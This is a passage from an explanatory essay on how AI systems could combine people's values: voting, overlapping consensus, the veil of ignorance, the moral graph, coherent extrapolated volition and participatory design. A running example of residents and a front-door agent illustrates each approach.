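But Baum acknowledges that the alternatives face similar choices. A designer who tells a system to maximise welfare must decide whether to count the welfare of animals and future people. The objection is therefore more a reason to justify all three choices openly than a reason to give up voting. Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral judgments elsewhere, often out of sight.

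Designers can at least check how much these choices affect the result. If the agent would delete the photographs whether or not the pupils have a vote, the residents can put off arguing about whether pupils should vote. If the pupils' votes would change the result, somebody has to defend leaving them out.

### Principles people could accept for different reasons

Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs would consider fair. One way is to find an overlapping consensus, a set of rules that people accept for different reasons. He thinks human rights are a promising candidate, because people have justified them within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

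People who endorse the same principles may agree only on the words. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented.

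A second way is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people choosing this way would probably want AI to be safe, and might also want opportunities for human control and a limit on the gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In the flats, someone who might turn out to be the nurse, the piano teacher or a pupil would have a reason to protect the nurse's sleep without banning lessons. The method requires hardly any data on what people want, but good information on how each policy would affect people in every position. It may also fail to produce a single answer, because cautious people might protect the worst-off person however much everyone else loses, while others would accept some risk for a higher average.

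Gabriel's third way is a democratic process that combines voting with discussion. He suggests that the three ways could work together. For instance, a consensus on rights could limit what a vote may decide.

### A graph of wiser values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject both voting on values and averaging them. They argue that people often disagree because their circumstances differ, and that people's values improve as they learn. An average leaves out both the circumstances and the learning.

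Their alternative, the moral graph, starts with interviews. A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 asks what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and leaves out purely practical considerations. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might consider whether it is open, which is practical, and whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reflects something they value for its own sake. The chatbot summarises the answers on a "values card", which the person can edit.

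The software then looks for pairs of cards where one value might improve on the other, and writes short stories about people who move from the first value to the second. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the software adds an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation. It ranks the cards with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, in which an arrow raises a card's rank more if it comes from a high-ranking card. Suppose some residents think "check who is calling" is wiser than "answer callers quickly", and others think "ask the person they came to see" is wiser than "check who is calling". Both sets of judgments then raise the rank of "ask the person they came to see".

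Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, chosen to match the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl wanted advice about an abortion, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework, and someone asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants produced a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

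Of the participants asked, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two consultations with Polis, the voting tool that Huang and colleagues used, and participants rated the moral graph higher than Polis on every relevant question. These ratings show that participants were satisfied with the process, but not that its results are wise.

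One result suggests that the method can bring out relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers one value on one subject.

The wisdom judgments are also open to doubt. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants the same change in reverse would be a useful test. Each person judged three stories, which gave about 1,500 judgments in all, or at most 15 per arrow on average. The method also relies on aggregation, since each arrow depends on a majority and the designers chose both the participants and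 the ranking method.

Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet tested a chatbot trained on the graph. They also expect some conflicts to have no balancing value that both sides accept. For those, they suggest separate systems for different people or another method, such as voting. The residents share a front door, so separate systems wouldn't work for them. If neither side in the courier dispute thinks the other's value is wiser, they may still have to vote.

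### From discussion to extrapolation

People can also learn from one another by talking before they vote. Some of the food charity's participants changed their views during the sessions. If the nurse explained her hours to the neighbours, some might support daytime quiet for the first time. Voter models fitted before the discussion would then be out of date, so the agent would need to collect new answers. But discussion doesn't guarantee better judgments, because a confident neighbour could talk the others into the same mistake.

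Yudkowsky (2004) takes the idea of learning to its extreme in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposes that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for B.

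Other cases require much longer extrapolations. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and long if the person couldn't understand it. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself. Under his proposal, a strong, clear wish shared by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. The proposal also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop safely instead of guessing.

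This would deal with many uninformed preferences, but it requires far more data than voting. Yudkowsky suggests the system might use a complete readout of each person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind. He says ordinary programming couldn't do the job. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the idea as a goal for an extremely advanced system whose builders are extremely confident they can align it with complicated goals. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the 2004 version obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

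People's wishes might also fail to converge, however much people learned. Baum objects that the designers would still have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate, since "humankind" leaves out animals and may leave out future people. Klingefjord and colleagues add that nobody could inspect the reasoning, whereas anyone can trace a value in the moral graph back to what people said.

| Approach | What it needs from people | What else it needs |
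|---|---|---|
| Voting on options | A choice or ranking for each decision | A list of voters and a list of options |
| Overlapping consensus | Which rules they accept, and what they understand them to mean | Someone to apply the rules to particular cases |
| Veil of ignorance | Very little | Facts about how each policy affects people in every position |
| Moral graph | An interview and judgments about stories, about 15 minutes in all | A language model, and another method for conflicts that remain |
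| Discussion, then voting | Several hours, and new answers afterwards | Reliable information and a fair chance for everyone to speak |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A brain readout or a model of each person's mind | A superintelligence that its builders can reliably align |

### Which decisions could people make together?

The residents can have a say in how the agent treats couriers without voting on every courier. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which the people affected by an AI system could help decide how it works. They could help decide whether anyone should build the system for a given purpose, which data it may learn from, who labels the data, what kind of model to use, what the training should reward, which values to instil and whether the finished system is good enough to use. They could also help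 decide which principles and sources of information should guide it in use. The paper is a conceptual framework and includes no study of real participants.

For each decision, Bachmann and colleagues suggest methods from social choice theory. For example, people could set conditions before they authorise a system, and choose the median vote for numerical limits. Suppose the residents vote on how many days the agent may keep photographs from the front door, and answer 0, 0, 1, 7, 7, 7, 30, 30 and 90. The median is 7 days, but if four parents of piano pupils could also vote, and all said 0, it would fall to 1 day.

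Bachmann and colleagues leave open how to identify the stakeholders and how much weight each should have. They suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could settle the weights democratically. Someone would have to appoint the council, which raises Baum's problem again, though residents might agree more easily on a council than on the weights. For technical choices such as the kind of model, the public could rely on expert organisations or vote on consequences such as energy use.

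Bachmann and colleagues say that complex collective procedures are typically infeasible once a system is running, and they recommend turning people's views into general principles beforehand. The nine residents could cast real votes in one evening on whether the agent should control the door at all, how long it keeps photographs and when it must ask a human. These principles would still leave many small decisions open, and predicted votes are one way to make them.

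### Can a predicted vote carry authority?

A vote provides information about what people want, and it can also give authority to a decision. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can show that people have actively endorsed a principle, which makes it binding in a way that a good justification alone does not. A model that predicts people's votes can supply some of the information, but it can't endorse anything on their behalf. Similarly, a landlord who knew exactly how a tenant would vote at a residents' meeting would still have no right to fill in her ballot.

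Yudkowsky gives a related warning about people who claim to know what others really want. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky says different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But an agent with nine short forms and a few answers from each resident has much less information about them than a friend would, so the warning seems to apply to it.

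Even so, without a predicted vote at six in the morning, the landlord's default setting may apply. A prediction based on the nurse's own answers takes some account of her, which is better than ignoring her.

The prediction would have more authority if she had agreed to its use. If she had tested her model on past decisions, allowed it to vote while she sleeps, and could overrule or withdraw it, the model would resemble a proxy she had appointed for a meeting. The food charity's participants came close to this, because those who finished chose which model would represent them. The Moral Machine's visitors never approved the models fitted to their answers, so calling the result their vote is an overstatement.

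A model can mispredict a resident's vote even if the resident agreed to its use. If the nine residents' models were as accurate as the food charity's (83 per cent) and made independent errors, the predicted majority would match the true one about 97 per cent of the time when the residents were split eight to one, but only 63 per cent of the time when they were split five to four. The predicted result is therefore least reliable in close votes, which neighbours are most likely to contest.

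Residents could also check whether taking part benefits them. Bachmann and colleagues propose running a system with and without one person's input and counting how often the input makes the result worse for her. The nurse could compare a month of decisions made with her model against those the agent would have made without it. If she often preferred the decisions made without it, she would have good reason to withdraw the model.

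For small decisions that are easy to reverse, such as tomorrow's temperature in the common room, it may be enough that a resident has consented to a model predicting her vote and can overrule it. A decision to keep photographs of children or refuse someone entry needs real votes or a rule that the residents have already approved. The residents could also vote in advance on what the agent should do when a predicted vote is close. For example, it could ask the courier to come back after seven.
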